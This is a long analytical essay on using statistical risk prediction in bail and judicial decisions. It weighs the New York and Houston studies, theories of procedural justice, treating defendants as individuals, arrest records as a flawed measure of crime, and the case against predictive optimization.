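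The researchers then tested how much these figures depend on the guess. Their worst case assumed that every defendant whom the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court if released. The reduction in missed appearances was still 58.3% of its original estimate, and the reduction in jailing was 44.2% of its own. That is roughly 14% fewer missed appearances or 18% fewer people in jail. These reductions are much smaller, but still large for a change that requires no new judges or jails.

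A second dataset covered 151,461 people charged with felonies in 40 large urban counties between 1990 and 2009. The model predicted whether a defendant would miss a court appearance or be arrested again, and either counted as "crime". In simulation, using the model reduced crime by 18.8% with the same number jailed, or reduced the number jailed by 24.5% with no more crime. This evidence is weaker because the national data do not identify the judges, so strict and lenient ones cannot be compared.

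All these simulations assume that courts follow the ranking in every case, which real judges don't. They measure how much better than judges the ranking could do, and the researchers present them that way. Little of the gain depends on advanced technology, since an ordinary logistic regression also beat the judges, and the machine learning model's gain was about 25% larger than the regression's.

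### The argument, premise by premise

The case for using such a ranking has three premises:

1. At bail, the law makes the decision depend only on a prediction of what the defendant will do if released.
2. Judges rank defendants badly by that risk, and a model ranks them better.
3. A better ranking is an improvement however much weight a society gives to jail compared with crime.

If all three are true, a court should use the better ranking. It does not have to settle any argument about values first, because people who want to jail fewer people and people who want to prevent more crime can both use it.

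The table gives the arithmetic behind the third premise, applying the New York results to 1,000 defendants. The total loss is the number of missed appearances plus *c* for each person detained, where *c* is now the harm of one detention relative to one missed appearance.

| Policy | Detained | Missed appearances | Total loss, *c* = 0.2 | Total loss, *c* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' decisions | 264 | 113 | 166 | 298 |
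| Model's ranking, same number detained | 264 | 85 | 138 | 270 |
| Model's ranking, same number of missed appearances | 154 | 113 | 144 | 221 |

At *c* = 0.2, the best use of the ranking is to prevent missed appearances, and at *c* = 0.7, it is to reduce the jail population. The best use changes at about *c* = 0.25. Either use beats the judges' decisions for any positive *c*, because the judges' policy has no advantage on either measure.

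This is a strong argument, and it is more modest than Posner's or Kaplow and Shavell's. It assumes only that, other things being equal, it is better to jail fewer people and to have fewer missed hearings, not that wealth or welfare is all that matters.

The arithmetic assumes that all detentions are equally bad and that all missed appearances are equally bad. Suppose the ranking leads a court to jail a defendant with a 45% risk of missing court instead of one with a 35% risk. On average, this prevents 0.1 missed appearances. But if the higher-risk defendant is raising a child alone, jailing them might do as much harm as 0.4 missed appearances, while jailing the other would do as much as 0.2. The switch would then do more harm than it prevents. A comparison like the one in the table would still count it as an improvement, because the same number of people are in jail and fewer appearances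 are missed.

The first premise is supposed to exclude such cases. If the law allows a judge to consider only the risk, then a defendant's child is relevant only as evidence about whether the defendant will return. New York law was roughly like this during the study. But the premise is open to doubt, because a law can make risk the only reason for detaining someone without requiring detention whenever the risk is high, and a judge may still have good reason not to jail a high-risk defendant. In most other places, judges must also consider public safety, so they have at least two risks to weigh, and ranking defendants by one risk may not rank them correctly by the other.

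The second premise depends on the first. The comparison of strict and lenient judges shows that judges do not jail people in order of their risk of missing court. This is a mistake only if they should follow that order. A judge who jails a low-risk defendant may have misjudged the risk, or may have had another aim.

### Omitted payoffs

Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem "omitted payoff bias". An omitted payoff is something the decision-maker rightly cares about but the model's objective leaves out. A model can beat a judge on the outcome in the data while doing worse on an omitted payoff, and researchers who study only that outcome will wrongly conclude that the judge is making mistakes.

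They looked for several such payoffs. Judges might have been trying to prevent violence, whatever state law told them to consider. But jailing the same number of defendants, chosen by their risk of missing court, would also have reduced new arrests by 11.1% and new arrests for violent crime by 15%. These risks are correlated closely enough that the judges had not been accepting more missed court dates to prevent violence.

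Judges might also have been trying to avoid racial disparities. Under the judges, 88.9% of the people in jail were Black or Hispanic, compared with 90.1% under the model's ranking. When the researchers required that neither group's numbers in jail rise, almost all of the reduction in missed appearances remained. They could also reduce the disparity below the judges' level and still have fewer missed appearances than under the judges.

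The data contained nothing about defendants' jobs or families, so Kleinberg and colleagues turned to a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia in which half of 16 judges received bail guidelines based on predicted risk. Those judges' decisions then matched the guidelines much more often than the other judges' decisions did. The researchers reason that judges who had already been balancing risk against family and work correctly would have had no reason to change.

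That inference is shaky. Judges may follow a guideline because it protects them from blame if something goes wrong, or because a printed recommendation draws their attention away from things it leaves out. We would expect the Philadelphia judges to behave as they did if they had learned something about risk, but also if they had begun to neglect the defendants' families, so their behavior doesn't show which happened.

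Kleinberg and colleagues decline to extend their argument to sentencing, even though a model can predict reoffending there too. A sentence has other aims, such as deterrence, and nobody records how well it serves them. They write that it would be "foolish" to think that predicting reoffending is enough to improve on the judge. They chose to study bail because the aims that the prediction leaves out there are few and specific.

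The case for efficiency in bail decisions is strong partly because the law limits what a bail judge may consider, and it weakens as more aims become legitimate. Bail and sentencing differ in this respect only by degree. If a judge may properly consider a defendant's child when deciding bail, then bail, like sentencing, has an aim that the measure of efficiency leaves out, and the size of the gain from ranking defendants better becomes uncertain.

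### Whether any objective could justify the judges' choices

Researchers can test whether any aim could explain a judge's decisions, rather than checking possible aims one at a time. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied such a test to the same New York records. Ludwig also worked on the earlier study. They examined the 25 busiest judges, who had handled 243,118 of the cases, and included only Black and white defendants.

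In the test, the researchers assume that each judge may weigh a needless detention against a missed appearance in any way, and may have any amount of private information about the defendants. They then look for decisions that would still make no sense.

Suppose a judge applies the same weights to all defendants under 25 of the same race. The judge should then release those whose risk is below a single threshold and jail those above it. Suppose also that 40% of the high-scoring members of this group whom the judge released missed court. The threshold must be at least 40%, or the judge would have jailed some of them. But if at most 25% of the low-scoring members whom the judge jailed would have missed court, the threshold must be 25% or lower. No threshold can meet both conditions, so no set of weights explains the judge's choices.

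The 25% in this example has to be inferred, because nobody saw what the jailed defendants would have done. The researchers got their limits from the cases of lenient judges. If these judges release nearly everyone in a low-scoring group and few of those released miss court, the group as a whole cannot be very risky, even if everyone the judges jailed would have missed court.

At least 20% of the 25 judges failed the test when their weights could vary with the defendant's race and age, and at least 32% failed when the weights could vary with race and with whether the charge was a felony. These figures are corrected for the chance that some judges would fail by bad luck when a study tests so many. Without the correction, about half failed. When the researchers counted a new arrest as well as a missed hearing, at least 64% of the judges failed.

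The mistakes were concentrated at the two ends of the risk scale, where judges treated the least risky and the most risky defendants too much alike. Their choices about defendants in the middle were all consistent with some set of weights. This supports the second premise for some judges, but less broadly than the earlier study's averages suggest. The judges who passed may also be making mistakes that the test is too lenient to detect.

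The test assumes that the weights judges give to what they care about may vary with the few characteristics the researchers chose, such as age, but with nothing else. Rambachan and Ludwig explain that they need this assumption because, if the weights could vary with every fact about a defendant, any decision could be right according to some objective, and no judge could fail the test.

They give family circumstances as an example of what could go wrong. The problem arises if the same circumstance makes a defendant more likely to miss court and also makes jail more harmful. A single parent with no childcare may well miss a hearing, and jailing that parent would seriously harm the child. In this test, a judge who releases such parents despite their high scores would look unable to recognize risk.

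Passing the test doesn't prove good judgment either. The test can detect inconsistent choices, but a judge's choices can be consistent and still unjust. Because the weights may vary with race, a judge who cared less about needlessly jailing Black defendants than white ones could pass.

Rambachan and Ludwig also simulated using a statistical rule in place of the judges who failed. The rule did better at most of the weights they tried, but when they set the relative weight of a needless detention between 0.3 and 0.8, it brought no improvement or did worse. They scored each policy by the worst result that the data could not rule out, so the rule might do better in practice. The result still limits the third premise. A ranking known to be better would help at any weight, but for a wide range of ordinary views about how bad a needless detention is, the New York data do not guarantee that replacing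 even these judges would help.

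## Rendering justice: the right result, the individual case and a fair hearing

The New York studies score judges by what defendants did after release, but a judge can score badly and still decide a case properly. Suppose a court releases the woman accused of stealing tools because there is only weak evidence that she is a risk, and she then misses her hearing. Despite the bad outcome, the decision was right in law because the judge had no lawful ground for holding her.

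People who say a court should do justice usually mean several things. The court should reach the result the law requires on the true facts. It should consider the woman's own circumstances, not only the group her record puts her in. It should treat her as it treats others whose cases are legally alike. It should hear her before it decides and give her its reasons.

These aims can conflict. The more details of a defendant's life the judge considers, the fewer other cases will be like hers. A proper hearing also takes time, so other defendants wait longer for theirs. A correct result looks the easiest of these aims to turn into an objective function, since a court could count its wrong decisions and try to make fewer. To count them, it would need a way to tell that a decision was wrong even though it had followed its own procedure.

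### When there is an error to count

In *A Theory of Justice* (1999), the philosopher John Rawls used the term "perfect procedural justice" for a procedure that reliably produces a result already known to be fair. For example, when two people share a cake, equal shares are fair, and they can get them by having one person cut and the other choose first. Rawls thought such procedures were rare in practical matters.

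Rawls uses the criminal trial as an example of imperfect procedural justice. The right result doesn't depend on the trial, since the court should convict the defendant if and only if they committed the offense. But no set of rules guarantees that result, so even a properly run trial can convict an innocent person.

Pure procedural justice has no independent standard for the result. If people freely make fair bets and nobody cheats, the resulting distribution of money is fair, whoever wins. Rawls added that someone must actually carry out the procedure. You can't justify taking ten dollars from a gambler by saying that he would probably have lost it in a fair bet.

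An error rate makes sense under imperfect procedural justice, where a procedure with fewer errors is better, other things being equal. Pure procedural justice leaves nothing to maximize once the procedure is fair.

Courts decide some questions that have a right answer and others that require only a fair procedure. A verdict on whether the woman took the tools can be wrong, because either she took them or she didn't. A ruling on whether a plaintiff missed a filing deadline can be wrong in the same way. But when a court draws a judge by lot, no particular judge is the right one for her, and any of them is acceptable if the draw is fair.

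The legal standard for bail settles some cases but not all. In Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, a magistrate may demand a cash bond in a misdemeanor case only on "clear and convincing" evidence that the defendant is a flight risk or a danger, according to *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026). A magistrate who ignores that standard makes an error. But the standard sets no numerical threshold, and two careful magistrates could disagree about a close case without either making a demonstrable mistake. One of the two results is binding because the person with the authority to decide reached it after a proper hearing. A predictor cannot make fewer errors than the magistrate in such a case, because neither result is an error.

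In *Crime Stories*, Morss argues against Rawls that even a criminal trial is pure procedural justice. On this view, nobody can know the true answer from outside the procedure, so a verdict is correct if the court followed the correct procedure. That is hard to accept when DNA evidence clears a prisoner years after a faultless trial, because most people would say the court convicted the wrong person. Morss allows that journalists may look for other kinds of truth about the event, but if they can find it, there is a standard independent of the procedure. Rawls's description better fits the fact-finding part of a court's work.

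It doesn't follow that a court must do everything possible to reduce its errors. Ronald Dworkin's *Principle, Policy, Procedure* points out that every criminal justice system uses less accurate procedures than it could, sometimes to save money and sometimes for other benefits, such as letting the police keep an informer's name secret. Dworkin asks what level of accuracy people are entitled to, if not the highest possible. Solum's *Procedural Justice* (2004), a theory of civil courts, gives the extreme case of a system that is always right but requires everyone in a dispute to spend their lives on fact-finding. Solum also notes that aiming for accuracy could mean accuracy in each case or in the system as a whole.

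### Three meanings of predictability

In *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Bex and Prakken examine this ambiguity for decision predictors. Some advocates hope that judges who consult a predictor will become more predictable and consistent. Bex and Prakken find three things this could mean.

Rendering justice could mean that a case gets the same result whichever judge hears it. A court could guarantee this by ordering every judge to follow the predictor. But some of the past rulings behind the predictions may have been wrong, and once all judges follow the predictor, its measured accuracy rises to 100% however bad the rulings are. If judges only consult it, they still don't know what their colleagues would decide, and they may feel pressure to accept the prediction and think less hard.

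Rendering justice could also mean that similar cases get similar results. A predictor that works from the text of past cases finds words and phrases that tend to go with a result. If two case files are almost identical but one says "with her consent" and the other "without her consent", the predictor may miss how much that difference matters. It may also predict different results for two cases because of a difference that has no legal importance.

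The last meaning would matter to a gambler who bets on hundreds of rulings. They want to be right as often as possible overall and usually know little about any single case. Bex and Prakken agree that a gambler like this should use the predictor.

### From a success rate to a single case

A judge is in a different position from the gambler. Suppose a predictor is right 80% of the time when it predicts a win for the claimant, and it predicts one in the case now in court. That record doesn't show that this claimant has an 80% chance of winning, let alone that a normal judge would rule for the claimant.

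Bex and Prakken explain the mistake with an example about names. Suppose 80% of people with an Italian first name are Italian. If you know only that a man is called Giovanni, it is reasonable to put the chance that he is Italian at 80%. If you then learn that his surname is Dutch, that estimate is no longer reasonable. Every person and every case belongs to many groups with different rates, and the statistics don't show which group to use. This is the reference class problem. A judge who has read the file always knows more about the case than the predicted result, so the 80% does not apply to that case.

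That argument shows that the judge should not take 80% as the probability for this case, but the prediction has some value. Giovanni's first name is still some evidence that he is Italian after you learn his surname. But nobody can tell the judge how much weight to give the prediction after considering the rest of the file.

The problem is less severe for risk scores. A bail judge has to estimate how likely the woman is to return to court, and a 30% score is evidence about that even if the judge also knows about her job. A predicted ruling, however, is not direct evidence of what the law requires.

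### The court and the bank

Bex and Prakken then grant their opponents a large assumption, supposing that research showed judges make fewer mistakes when they always follow a predictor than when they study each case. They ask whether it would then be rational for a judge to follow the predictor.

Bex and Prakken compare the judge to a bank deciding on a loan. The bank wants to keep its losses low over thousands of loans, so it can sensibly rely on default rates for types of customers, even if it misjudges some of them. A customer wants the bank to consider the facts that set them apart from others of the same type. Bex and Prakken see no objection in principle to a court relying on a predictor that has proved to reduce errors if its main aim is to make as few errors as possible over many cases, but they think the prediction is irrelevant if the main aim is to do justice in the case at hand.

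They leave the choice to legal policy but believe that most existing procedures aim at individual justice. A judge who always followed the prediction would ignore the particulars of the case and very likely break procedural rules.

The analogy leaves out an important difference between banks and courts. A bank and its customer may want opposite things, since someone who is going to default still wants the loan, but an innocent defendant and a court that wants few errors both want an acquittal. If the predictor is right more often, following it doesn't obviously sacrifice the individual defendant for the sake of average accuracy.

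### A predictor that is wrong half as often

Suppose a predictor errs in 5% of cases and a judge errs in 10%. Each case has two possible results, and exactly one of them is correct. Over 1,000 cases, the results might look like this:

| | Predictor right | Predictor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right | 870 | 30 |
| Judge wrong | 80 | 20 |

The judge and the predictor disagree in 110 cases, and the predictor is right in 80 of them, or 73%. If the judge knows nothing about a case except that the two disagree, changing the ruling is more likely to produce the correct result, so even a judge who cares only about this one case has reason to change it. A defendant who wanted the correct result and knew nothing unusual about the case would also choose the predictor.

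But judges often do know something unusual about a case. Suppose that in 40 of the 110 disagreements, the judge has seen a fact that the predictor did not have, such as a document that arrived late, and that the judge is right in 25 of those 40. A judge who follows the predictor except in those 40 cases makes 40 errors in total: the 20 that both get wrong, 15 mistaken overrides, and 5 cases where the judge followed the predictor but the judge's own view was right. This is fewer than the 50 errors the predictor makes alone and the 100 the judge makes alone. Close attention to the individual case can therefore reduce errors over many cases.

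This works only if judges recognize the exceptions. Overriding the predictor helps if the judge is right in more than half of the overrides, and otherwise it does harm. Kleinberg and colleagues give a reason to doubt that judges can do this. They found that what judges notice outside the record tends to make their predictions worse, although those predictions concern the risk of missing court, not the legal merits of a case. Bex and Prakken also worry that judges who mix the prediction with their own view could lose the predictor's advantage in accuracy.

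It would also be hard to show that the predictor's error rate is 5%. Researchers usually have only judges' rulings to test it against. If judges are wrong in 10% of cases and the predictor matches them in 95%, its true error rate could be anywhere from 5% to 15%. It is 5% if the judge was wrong in every case where the two disagree, and 15% if the judge was right in all of them. To find the true rate, someone would have to determine the correct results independently, perhaps by asking a panel of experienced judges to study the cases at length. Where the law allows more than one result, even that panel could not establish an error rate.

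### What a hearing and reasons add

Even if following the predictor without a hearing produced the fewest errors, a court might still owe the woman a hearing. *Why Care About Fair Legal Procedures* (2024), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes a disagreement about why legal procedures are valuable. Dworkin held that they are valuable because they reduce mistakes, while Denise Meyerson holds that they are also valuable in themselves.

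One of the Harris County bail forms shows how a hearing can prevent a mistake. The defendant had missed court, and he told the magistrate that he had been in custody elsewhere at the time. The magistrate released him without requiring any money up front. The researchers' data did not contain that explanation, so a model with only those data could not have used it.

Solum goes further in *Procedural Justice*, arguing that a procedure is usually fair only if the people it will bind have a reasonable opportunity to take part, and that this requirement does not reduce to accuracy or cost. A perfect predictor would not satisfy it. Rawls's point about bets explains why someone might agree, because knowing how a hearing would have ended is different from holding one. Someone who accepts Dworkin's view would say that a perfect predictor leaves the defendant with nothing to complain about. I doubt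 that answer would satisfy many people who had lost their liberty or their home without a chance to speak, but their dissatisfaction alone does not prove that the court wronged them.

Human judges can also fail to give defendants a hearing, as they did in the Utah bail trial. Removing the risk score would not have given those defendants one.

Courts also owe the parties reasons for their decisions, and a success rate is not a legal reason. A losing party can appeal against a mistaken reading of a contract but cannot answer the statement that cases with similar texts usually lose. Bex and Prakken (2021), in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, concluded that a predictor can help in an individual case only if it provides a legal justification for its prediction, and that the judge should then consider only the justification.

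They were writing about systems that mostly picked up statistical patterns in words. Language models can now write fluent legal arguments, so producing a justification is no longer the main obstacle. But the share of rulings a system predicts correctly does not show whether its justifications are good. Bex and Prakken's later paper proposes that legal experts rate the explanations, much as doctors once rated the advice of MYCIN, an early medical expert system. It also calls for experiments to test whether judges decide better with such explanations. A judge can use a sound explanation like an argument from a good lawyer and ignore that it came with a prediction.

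### Judging people by their group

On November 28, 2026, India's former Chief Justice D.Y. Chandrachud said that AI must not decide bail based on probability scores, as Jha reported in *Bail can't be based on probability scores*. Many people share the intuition behind his view. A score treats a defendant as one of a group of people with similar records, and she may feel that a court should judge her as an individual.

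A judge without a risk score also reasons from groups. If the judge releases a defendant because she has a steady job, the reason is presumably that people with steady jobs tend to come back to court. *What It Means to Respect Individuality* (Liu and Liang, 2020) makes the point that evidence that looks individual can depend on a generalization just as much as a statistic does. Hearing one person call another "sweetie" seems to be evidence about those two people in particular, but it suggests that they are a couple only because people who aren't couples rarely talk that way.

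If that is right, "treat me as an individual" cannot mean "don't generalize about me". Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, takes it to mean respecting a person's autonomy, their capacity to make their own choices. Sabera, in *Beyond "Fairness"*, divides this account into two conditions. A court should give weight to a person's past choices as their own, and it should recognize that the person can still reflect and choose differently. Statistics are acceptable if they draw on relevant information about the person's choices and leave room for new ones. The court must make a reasonable effort to collect the facts, but it doesn't have to collect every possible one.

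The PSA does moderately well on the first condition. Past convictions are largely the result of a defendant's own choices, and missed hearings often are, but being 22 is not. The second condition is more demanding. A court that releases the woman and sends her a reminder lets her choose whether to return. If it jails her because of a 30% risk, it takes that choice away. Sabera concludes that predictions should not justify punishment or policing, and that detention before any harm occurs requires highly suspicious conduct by the person and the threat of a serious offense.

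Renee Jorgensen instead understands the right as a claim to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of the law. On that view, a court may use a predictive factor if people can control it, if the public can see and criticize it, and if the burden it puts on a person is smaller than that person's benefit. The PSA's published points meet the openness condition. Sabera replies that control is often an illusion, since having friends with arrest records, for example, depends a lot on where someone grew up.

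Eidelson's account doesn't treat generalizing as wrong in itself, so the fact that judges generalize too is no objection to it. On this account, jailing defendants for being young would be equally objectionable whether a judge or a formula made the decision. The account therefore gives little support to the idea that a decision is more individual simply because a human made it.

### The defense of discretion

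Peng and Simard-Halm (2020), in *The Perils of Objectivity*, defend human discretion more directly. They argue that the aims of criminal justice compete and that nobody agrees on the ideal result, so a system builder has nothing to optimize ("there is no objective function to achieve"). They cite Joanna Shapland, who found 876 possible mitigating factors in defense speeches in the United Kingdom. They also cite Tom Tyler's work on what makes people regard a legal process as fair, including whether they could tell their side of the story and whether officials treated them with respect. Peng and Simard-Halm think that only a human can weigh so many considerations and give defendants that kind of hearing.

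The 876 factors are good evidence that no list of inputs will cover everything that might matter. But a judge who learns of a dozen of them still has to reach one decision, and so gives each some weight, even if nobody writes the weights down. People can disagree about the right weights and still recognize that some are indefensible, such as giving less weight to the harm of needlessly jailing Black defendants than other defendants.

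Discretion also makes such weights hard to detect. If every case is too particular to compare with others, nobody can show that a judge treats one race worse than another. Peng and Simard-Halm acknowledge that some of the biases in judges' discretion are bigoted, and they want to improve discretion as well as preserve it. To improve it, someone must be able to say that two cases were alike and that the judge should have decided them the same way.

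Their argument also assumes that judges with discretion use it to respond to the many particulars of a case.

### Twenty-one magistrates in Houston

Manchanda and colleagues tested something close to that assumption. They collected 22,361 cases in Harris County from 2020 to early 2025 and modeled the decisions of 21 magistrates. A federal court settlement had replaced the county's fixed table of bail amounts with individual decisions. Most people arrested for misdemeanors now go home without a hearing, so the cases in the study were the more serious ones. At each hearing, a prosecutor and a public defender spoke, and the magistrate chose between a personal bond, which requires no money up front, and a secured bond, which does. Magistrates granted a personal bond in 17.5% of the cases.

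For each magistrate, the researchers generated every small decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions such as whether the defendant is over 24, that reproduced the magistrate's decisions about as well as the best tree did. About 18% of the decisions did not fit any of that magistrate's trees. The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of these decisions, and each involved a recording error, information from outside the county or a detail missing from the data. In one pair of family assault cases with similar records, the magistrate released a man who had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle but required money from one who had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their baby.

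The researchers then removed the 18% of decisions that formulas fitted worst and fitted one tree, at most five questions deep, to each magistrate's remaining decisions. These trees matched between 75% and 100% of the remaining decisions, and at least 85% for 17 of the 21 magistrates. The removal inflates these figures, since a tree that matches 85% of the remaining 82% accounts for about 70% of all the decisions. Still, answering a few questions is enough to reproduce most of the decisions that most of these magistrates made.

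The fitted rules differed between magistrates. Age mattered for all 21 magistrates, and the number of past warrants mattered for 19. Race was among the 15 most important inputs for 12 magistrates, although this doesn't show whether they responded to race itself or to something correlated with it. The rules for two of the magistrates gave opposite results for 94% of defendants aged 24 or younger.

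The researchers also matched similar cases and found that a magistrate decided two of them the same way about 76% of the time, while two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. They describe the second figure as close to random guessing. But most decisions went the same way, so even two magistrates who each granted personal bonds at random to 17.5% of defendants would agree about 71% of the time. The 55% may partly reflect large differences in how often magistrates release people, or the way the researchers sampled the cases. The magistrates' caseloads also differed somewhat, and cases that look alike in the data may differ in severity, as the two assaults did. The gap between 76% and 55% is more informative than either figure alone, and it suggests that a defendant's chance of release depends considerably on which magistrate is on duty.

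This weakens the argument for individual judgment. Many of these decisions seem to follow a short formula that varies from one magistrate to the next, whereas defenders of individual judgment compare formulas with a judge who weighs everything about a person. A defendant judged by such a varying formula benefits little from individual attention and loses equal treatment.

The study does not show that the hearings were pointless. A magistrate may listen carefully to everyone and find that age and past record usually settle the matter. In some of the cases that the trees could not explain, a particular fact seems to have changed the result, and the magistrate could not have known in advance which hearings would reveal such a fact. The study therefore gives more reason to question each magistrate's freedom to set private weights than to question the defendant's chance to speak.

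A court could make its magistrates more consistent by giving them all the same predictor, trained on their past decisions. But that would blend their 21 conflicting rules, including any improper use of race, into a single rule that nobody chose. Someone would still have to decide whether being under 25 should count for or against release.

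## Public safety as a target, and what arrest records measure instead

Suppose the Houston magistrates gave up their separate rules and agreed to decide bail by public safety alone. They would want to know whether a defendant will hurt someone if released. No court has data on that, so developers usually train their models to predict new arrests.

A harm appears in the data as an arrest only if it is a crime, someone reports it or the police notice it, the police arrest somebody, and a clerk enters the arrest in a database that the developer uses. At each step, some dangerous people drop out of the data, and some harmless people can enter it.

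### From harm to a recorded arrest

Many crimes do little harm to other people. The PSA's new-arrest score covers any arrest, even one by citation, so a stabbing and a shoplifting charge both count as a 1. Gouldin (2020), in *Reforming Pretrial Decision-Making*, objects that some tools give the same weight to the risk that a defendant will use drugs, sell them or assault someone. Of about eight tools then in use, only the PSA and COMPAS, a commercial tool, predicted violent crime separately. People might well accept a 30% risk of a petty offense but not of an assault, and a court can't treat these risks differently if it has only a single score for all crime. Conversely, some harmful conduct is legal and never enters the data, though most of it is outside a bail court's concern.

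Predicting only violent arrests is the obvious remedy, but it leaves a model with few examples to learn from because such arrests are rare. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) describes the developer's choice as one between more data and more meaningful data.

Arrest records leave out every crime that the police never hear about. A man who beats a partner too frightened to call the police goes into the data as a 0, the same as someone who hurt nobody. Drug possession usually has no victim to report it, so police find it mostly by searching people, and the number of cases depends on whom they search. False accusations also put some innocent people in the records.

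Police fail to solve some of the crimes they know about, and they arrest some innocent people. The outcome variable is 1 for anyone arrested, even an innocent person whose charge the prosecutor drops a week later. Most of the PSA's inputs about a defendant's past are convictions, which courts have at least checked, but two of the three outcomes it predicts are arrests.

These errors matter more because they fall unevenly. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite survey data in which Black people are about 12.5% of illegal drug users in the United States but 29% of those arrested for drug offenses. By those figures, a Black drug user is nearly three times as likely to be arrested as a drug user who isn't Black. The comparison is rough because the arrests include those for selling, while the survey figure concerns use. Marijuana possession gives a cleaner comparison. Black and white people are about equally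 likely to use marijuana illegally, but police arrest Black people for possessing it at about twice the rate they arrest white people.

The last step depends on clerks and on whoever assembles the data. A county's records may omit an arrest in the next state. The best-known dataset in this field, which the news organization ProPublica compiled on defendants in Broward County, Florida, has a different fault. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite a later check which found that ProPublica required two years of follow-up only for people with no new arrest. People with a new arrest stayed in the data even if their records covered less time, which makes new arrests look more common than they were.

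The earlier example of 1,000 defendants assumed that every new arrest reflected a real crime. Without that assumption, a model can predict arrests accurately and still be a poor measure of danger. Suppose that in each of two neighborhoods, 200 of every 1,000 released defendants commit a crime. Police arrest half of the offenders in the first neighborhood and a quarter of those in the second. A well-calibrated model will assign a 10% risk of arrest to people in the first neighborhood and a 5% risk to people in the second. A court with a threshold of 8% would then jail everyone from the first neighborhood and nobody from the second, although the two groups are equally dangerous.

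More data would not fix this, because the model already predicts arrests correctly. The usual tests would not reveal it either, since they compare the predictions with the same arrest records.

### Missing court and fleeing

Courts also hold people to make sure they come back, and here too the recorded event is broader than the one courts are worried about. Judges and lawyers talk about "flight risk", which suggests a defendant fleeing the state, but risk assessment tools predict failure to appear, which also includes missing court after writing down the wrong date.

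Gouldin divides people who miss court into three groups. Some flee the jurisdiction, and Gouldin thinks this group is small and perhaps shrinking. "Local absconders" stay in the area but keep avoiding the court. The rest are "low-cost nonappearances", people who are easier to get to court and easier to bring back if they miss a date. The groups differ in what people intended, how long they stay away, how hard they are to find and what would have brought them to court. When Gouldin was writing, no tool in use distinguished between them.

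Statutes often refer to the broader risk that a defendant will not appear, without distinguishing defendants who flee from those who miss court for other reasons. Courts have reason to care about any absence, because it delays the case. But forgetfulness is a poor reason to jail someone. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) adds the same points for a missed hearing whether the defendant hid from the police or had a babysitter cancel.

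This also affects the New York evidence that judges rank defendants badly, because the researchers measured the ranking by missed court appearances. A judge who was good at spotting people about to flee, but who released people likely to miss court by oversleeping, would have scored badly. Nobody knows how many New York judges were doing this, and the data could not have shown it.

### What a text message does

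Randomized trials of court reminders give some idea of how many missed court dates have nothing to do with fleeing. For *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates* (2023), Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues worked with the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, and randomly assigned 5,709 clients to receive automatic text messages or none. The messages went out seven days, three days and one day before each court date, in English, Spanish or Vietnamese.

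| Outcome | No reminders (2,811 clients) | Reminders (2,898 clients) |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant for missing the first court date | 12.1% | 9.7% |
| Warrant for missing any court date | 20.7% | 17.6% |
| Jailed because of a missed date | 6.2% | 4.8% |

Reminders therefore prevented about a fifth of the warrants at the first court date and a similar share of the jailings. The jail result is the least certain. The true reduction could plausibly be from 0.2 to 2.5 percentage points.

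Chohlas-Wood and colleagues list five earlier trials by other teams, which had mixed results. The two largest, with 20,234 and 30,870 defendants, found that text messages cut missed appearances by 26% and 39%, but both covered only minor cases. Two others found smaller reductions, and the smallest, with 946 defendants, found slightly more warrants among people who got the messages. All three of these results could have been due to chance. The Santa Clara trial included felonies, and its participants already had a lawyer's office to keep them informed, so it is a fairly demanding test of text messages.

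Someone who comes to court because of a text message was not determined to escape, so the trial suggests that at least a fifth of the warrants issued at the first court date went to people who were not fleeing in any serious sense. The true share is probably larger. Some defendants miss court because they lack a car or childcare, or can't get the morning off work. They aren't fleeing either, but a text doesn't help them.

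The messages cost roughly 60 cents per defendant per case. The county has to text about 32 clients to keep one more free of any warrant, which costs about $19. That excludes the cost of building the system, but a day in jail costs several times more than $19.

A defendant's risk of missing court also depends on whether the county sends reminders. Suppose the woman accused of stealing tools has a 30% risk without reminders, and that reminders reduce it by a fifth, as they did for the average client. Her risk with reminders is then 24%. A court with a threshold of 25% would jail her only if the county sends no reminders. A model trained on cases from before the reminders began would still put her risk at 30%.

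### The argument against predictive optimization

If the recorded outcome differs this much from the real aim, perhaps courts should not base decisions on such predictions at all. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue for something close to that in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They searched 387 articles, reports and web pages and found 47 likely examples of predictive optimization, in courts and elsewhere. They studied eight closely, including COMPAS, a hiring tool and a tool that scores families for risk of child maltreatment.

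They raise seven objections and find at least partial evidence for each in every case, though for a life insurance tool all of that evidence is partial or circumstantial.

Their most important objection here is about measurement. They call what a developer cares about the "construct" and what the model predicts the "target". At bail, the construct is crime or flight, and the target is a new arrest or a missed court date. Even if a model predicts the target well, the claim that it accurately predicts the construct fails to the extent that the two differ. If the difference also varies with race, the claim that the model is fair fails too. Social scientists routinely use imperfect measures, but mostly to draw conclusions about groups, whereas a court uses the measure to decide what happens to one person.

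Wang and colleagues also object that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A model that predicts missed hearings doesn't show whether jail, a ride or a text message would work best, and a court that organizes its work around the prediction may never try offering rides. Another objection is that a risk score can mean different things in different places. In some places that use the PSA, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data used to build the tool. The same score then means a much lower risk, and the court may jail people based on the higher risk in the original data.

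They conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate". They ask only that a system deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers promised, without relying on any particular theory of legitimacy. They place the burden of proof on developers rather than critics, and offer 27 questions for developers to answer before anyone uses the system.

There is also a serious case for predictive systems, and Wang and colleagues present two versions of it. Johnson and Zhang compare these systems with the rules that officials write by hand. Those rules often have vague goals, their categories are crude, nobody tests whether they work, and well-organized groups lobby for rules that favor their own members. A model at least has a stated target that people can check.

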